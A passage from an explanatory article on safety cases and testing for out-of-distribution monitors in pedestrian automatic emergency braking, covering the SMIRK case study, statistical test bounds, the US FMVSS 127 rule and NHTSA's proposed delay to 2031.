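According to Borg and colleagues, standards such as SOTIF set high-level requirements but leave each company to decide how to collect evidence and argue that it is sufficient. They mention another standard, ISO 8800 on road vehicles and artificial intelligence, which was still to come when they wrote. For the details of their safety case they used AMLAS, a method from the University of York for machine-learning components. It has six stages:

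| Stage | Task | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Define what the safety case covers and how it fits the safety work on the rest of the system | Pedestrian recognition for emergency braking on a simulated rural road |
| 2. Requirements | Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component | Limits on misses, false positives, position errors and processing time |
| 3. Data | Specify and produce the development, internal test and verification data | Eight human figures and five shapes, divided among the three sets |
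| 4. Learning | Train the model and check it on the internal test data | A YOLO detector and an autoencoder |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that had no influence on training | Three figures and two shapes that were new to both networks |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test the whole system in its operational design domain (ODD) | Simulated drives toward pedestrians and shapes |

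Each stage ends with an argument that its task has been done adequately. These arguments and 34 items of evidence, called artefacts, form the safety case for the component. AMLAS also provides standard patterns for the arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its evidence.

Borg and colleagues believe they are the first to apply AMLAS comprehensively, apart from the people who developed it. They found that even a system for one pedestrian on an empty rural road needs a large safety case.

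Some of the most important decisions about a monitor come in the data stage. Hodge and colleagues list four properties the data should have: completeness, robustness, accuracy and balance. Completeness is especially difficult for a monitor that can block braking, because the data have to represent every kind of person the monitor must accept. SMIRK has to recognize upright pedestrians regardless of their appearance, but its development data contain only three adults.

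In the learning stage, developers choose among many candidate models using a fitness function, which combines several kinds of error into one score. Borg and colleagues warn that this function involves essential trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it. For example, giving equal weight to a missed pedestrian and a false positive treats them as equally bad. Setting a monitor's alarm threshold involves the same kind of trade-off.

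SMIRK's monitor looked almost harmless on the internal test data, and its problem with the construction worker appeared only in the separate verification data. Hodge and colleagues add that independent testers should do the verification. People who did not build the monitor may be more willing to look for pedestrians that it rejects.

Borg and colleagues claim that their safety evidence is sufficient for the machine learning in SMIRK. This is hard to accept for the monitor, because the limit on misses is an average over all pedestrians, which hid how often the monitor rejected correct detections of one type. Limiting how many correct detections the monitor may reject for each type of pedestrian would have exposed the problem.

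### How many successful tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a share p of all situations, and engineers test it in n situations that they choose independently and at random. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the chance of a test with no failures would be less than 5%.

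| Tests without a failure | Failure rates excluded |
|---|---|
| 13 (SMIRK's original drives toward shapes) | Above 21% |
| 26 (the same drives with repeats) | Above 11% |
| 50 (all drives toward pedestrians) | Above 5.8% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

A single failure in n tests raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so engineers need about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to exclude rates above 0.1%. If they fix the fault, only tests run after the fix count toward the new bound.

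The SMIRK team chose its scenarios by pairwise selection rather than at random. This method finds faults well, but it does not reproduce the mix of situations on a road, and the repeats were close copies of the originals. The bounds in the table are therefore too optimistic for SMIRK, and correcting them requires further assumptions about how the chosen scenarios relate to the rest.

A large number of images does not solve this problem. SMIRK's verification data contain more than 150,000 images of pedestrians within 80 m, but they show only three different figures. The sample size for estimating what share of pedestrian kinds the monitor would reject is therefore three. Even if the team had picked those figures at random and the monitor had accepted them all, the result would rule out only a rejection rate above 63% of kinds, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 different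 figures, picked at random and all accepted.

Random driving on public roads would give a fairer sample, but emergencies are rare. Suppose again that a car meets one imminent collision in 1,000 hours. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the system would have to handle 299 emergencies without a miss, which would take about 300,000 hours. Showing that false braking happens less than once in 100,000 hours would also take about 300,000 hours of driving, with no false braking in that time.

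A thousand cars, each driven for 300 hours, could collect 300,000 hours in one year. But a software update may change the detector or the monitor before the year ends. Terrosi and colleagues' experiments showed that results from the old version may then no longer hold.

### No fair sample of the unfamiliar

The weakest part of a monitor's safety case is the claim that it detects the inputs that matter. A statistical bound applies only to the population from which engineers draw their tests. For ordinary driving, they can approximate that population by recording many journeys. They can't do the same for unfamiliar objects and scenes, because nobody has a list of all those a car might meet or knows how often each occurs.

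SMIRK's team used a cylinder to set the alarm threshold, and a cube and a pyramid for the final test. If the monitor rejected both test shapes, that would rule out only that it accepts more than 78% of kinds of unfamiliar object, and only if the two shapes were drawn at random from all such objects. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of synthetic negative examples as one of their main lessons.

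Developers could instead take unfamiliar inputs from recorded journeys, at the rate at which they naturally occur. The sample would be fair but very small. If one radar alert in 10,000 concerned an unfamiliar object, collecting 299 such objects would take about three million alerts, and people would have to decide which objects were unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues also point out that some data are too dangerous or too expensive to collect. Images of people stepping in front of fast cars are one example.

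A cheaper option is to train the networks without some familiar categories, such as construction workers, wheelchair users or people carrying large objects, and then test whether the monitor rejects them. This would be a strong test of whether a blocking alarm is acceptable, since the correct response to all these people is known, but it would cover only the categories the team thought of.

Relating an alarm threshold to a safety requirement is also difficult. Dario and colleagues explain that traditional safety monitors check properties that experts can state in terms of the whole system, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. Rules about the activity inside a neural network reveal little about the safety of the vehicle. Similarly, SMIRK's threshold of 0.004 for the reconstruction error does not come from an analysis of braking distances or injuries. Developers can justify it only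 with test results, so the justification depends on what they tested.

### What the US rule requires

Governments also set tests that every new car must pass. In the United States, NHTSA adopted a set of them in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. The standard requires AEB with pedestrian detection, along with a collision warning, in new cars and light trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarizes its main demands:

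| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead in the same lane | Avoid the collision completely at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) |
| Imminent collision with a vehicle | Brake automatically at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) |
| Pedestrian | Brake automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) |
| Light conditions | Detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness |

In November 2024, NHTSA made small changes to its automatic emergency braking standard in response to industry petitions. One corrected an error in the test where a pedestrian crosses the road from behind an obstruction, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

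These requirements concern what the car does, so a car could meet them with or without an OOD monitor. The tests also leave a monitor little time. At 62 mph, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 48 m to stop, so it must start braking 1.7 s before it would reach a stationary vehicle. If the monitor needs one more image at four images a second, the car travels another 7 m before braking.

A fixed track test provides very little evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the carmaker knows the speeds, lighting and appearance of the test objects years in advance and can include them all in the training data. Darkness may be unfamiliar to a detector trained on daytime images, but not once the developers train it for the test.

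On the test track, a good OOD monitor should raise no alarm. The test can reveal a blocking alarm, where the monitor wrongly rejects the test dummy, but it can't distinguish a good monitor from one that never raises an alarm. If the monitor rejected the dummy, the developers could add images of the dummy to its training data. The car would then pass, but the monitor might still reject a construction worker.

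A track test for false braking has the same limitation, because a car that correctly ignores one known object may still brake for a bridge or shadow that the test did not include.

A regulator could test monitors with secret objects that change every year. This would be a better test, but awkward in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and need to know in advance what the vehicles must do.

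### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced that it wants to move the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers, and companies that complete or alter vehicles, would have until 1 September 2032 instead of 2030 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

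NHTSA has proposed moving major carmakers' deadline from 2029 to 2031 but has not adopted the change. It issued a notice of proposed rulemaking, and the public has 60 days from the notice's publication in the Federal Register to comment. Land Line's *NHTSA* incorrectly reports that major carmakers "now have until" 2031, while a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* correctly calls the delay a proposal. As Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explained before the announcement, the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

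NHTSA's main reason is that the technology has progressed less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests, model-year 2025 vehicles had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In the notice, quoted by Land Line, NHTSA says it is uncertain whether carmakers' fleets can comply in time. Carmakers could not certify vehicles that fail the standard, and so could not sell them.

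Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organizations and insurers, points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the 2024 rule gave the industry more than five years to comply. But NHTSA's preliminary tests suggest that many current systems would not meet the standard. The delay could still lead to preventable deaths and injuries, since NHTSA has estimated that the rule, once in effect, would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

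The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, sued in January 2025 to block the AEB rule, and the case is still pending. The group considers it unrealistic to require cars to avoid every collision with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. Its president, John Bozzella, said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars with AEB behave unpredictably and erratically.

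This concern has some physical basis. A car that must avoid a collision at 62 mph has to start braking when the vehicle ahead is still 48 m away, when the driver may be about to change lanes. The earlier a system must brake, the more often it will brake for a situation that would have resolved itself. How often this would happen has to be measured, and NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and on the risks of unexpected braking.

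The proposal would also clarify how far the test speed may deviate from its target, which matters because braking distance increases with the square of the speed. At 62 mph, driving 1% too fast adds about 1 m to the 48 m the car needs to stop.

Another change would add procedures to verify that the system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. This part of the proposal is the closest to a runtime monitor. However, an unfamiliar image is not a malfunction under ISO 26262, because nothing is broken. A car could detect a failed camera and warn the driver without being able to recognize an unfamiliar scene.

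### Judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system

Some researchers want to judge monitors by how they affect the system's safety. Borg and colleagues cite earlier findings that a machine-learning model's accuracy can't establish safety and that testing the model alone misses many safety violations. This was one reason they tested SMIRK in simulated drives as well as on images.

Dario and colleagues propose a common framework for three kinds of monitor: OOD monitors, monitors that predict the model's errors, and ODD monitors, which check whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. They want researchers to compare all three with the same safety-oriented measures, since all are meant to reject wrong predictions.

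SMIRK's detector recognized a construction worker, but its monitor often rejected him. How such a rejection is scored depends on the measure. A benchmark that rewards flagging unfamiliar inputs could count it as a success, while a measure based on the detector's errors would count it as a false alarm. A measure based on the whole system would count it as a missed obstacle if it kept the car from braking.

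The main objection to system-level measures, such as Guerin and colleagues' Safety Gain, is that they depend on the mix of test scenarios. Suppose a monitor prevents 100 collisions in every 1,000 emergencies in fog but causes five in every 1,000 in clear weather. If half of the test scenarios have fog, the monitor prevents a net 47.5 collisions per 1,000 emergencies. If only 2% of emergencies on real roads happen in fog, it causes a net 2.9 collisions per 1,000. The monitor improves safety only if fog accounts for more than about 4.8% of emergencies, and the developers may not know the actual share.

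An average can also hide harm to a particular group. A monitor could have a positive Safety Gain because it prevents many rear-end collisions, even if it makes the car less likely to brake for road workers. Whether that is acceptable is partly an ethical question, so it can't be decided from a single score. Developers can at least report results separately for each type of pedestrian.

System-level tests also require many encounters with obstacles. In the worked example, braking on an alarm reduced the share of missed obstacles from 2% to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, engineers would need about 1,500 encounters with the monitor running and another 1,500 without it.

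A simulator makes the comparison much easier because engineers can run the same encounter with and without the monitor. If everything else in the simulation is identical, any difference is due to the monitor. In about 12 of 1,000 such pairs of runs, only the car with the monitor would brake for the obstacle. The accuracy of this result depends on how closely the simulation matches real driving.

Testing the individual parts is still necessary to find the cause of a failure, and sometimes to detect the failure at all, as with SMIRK's construction worker.
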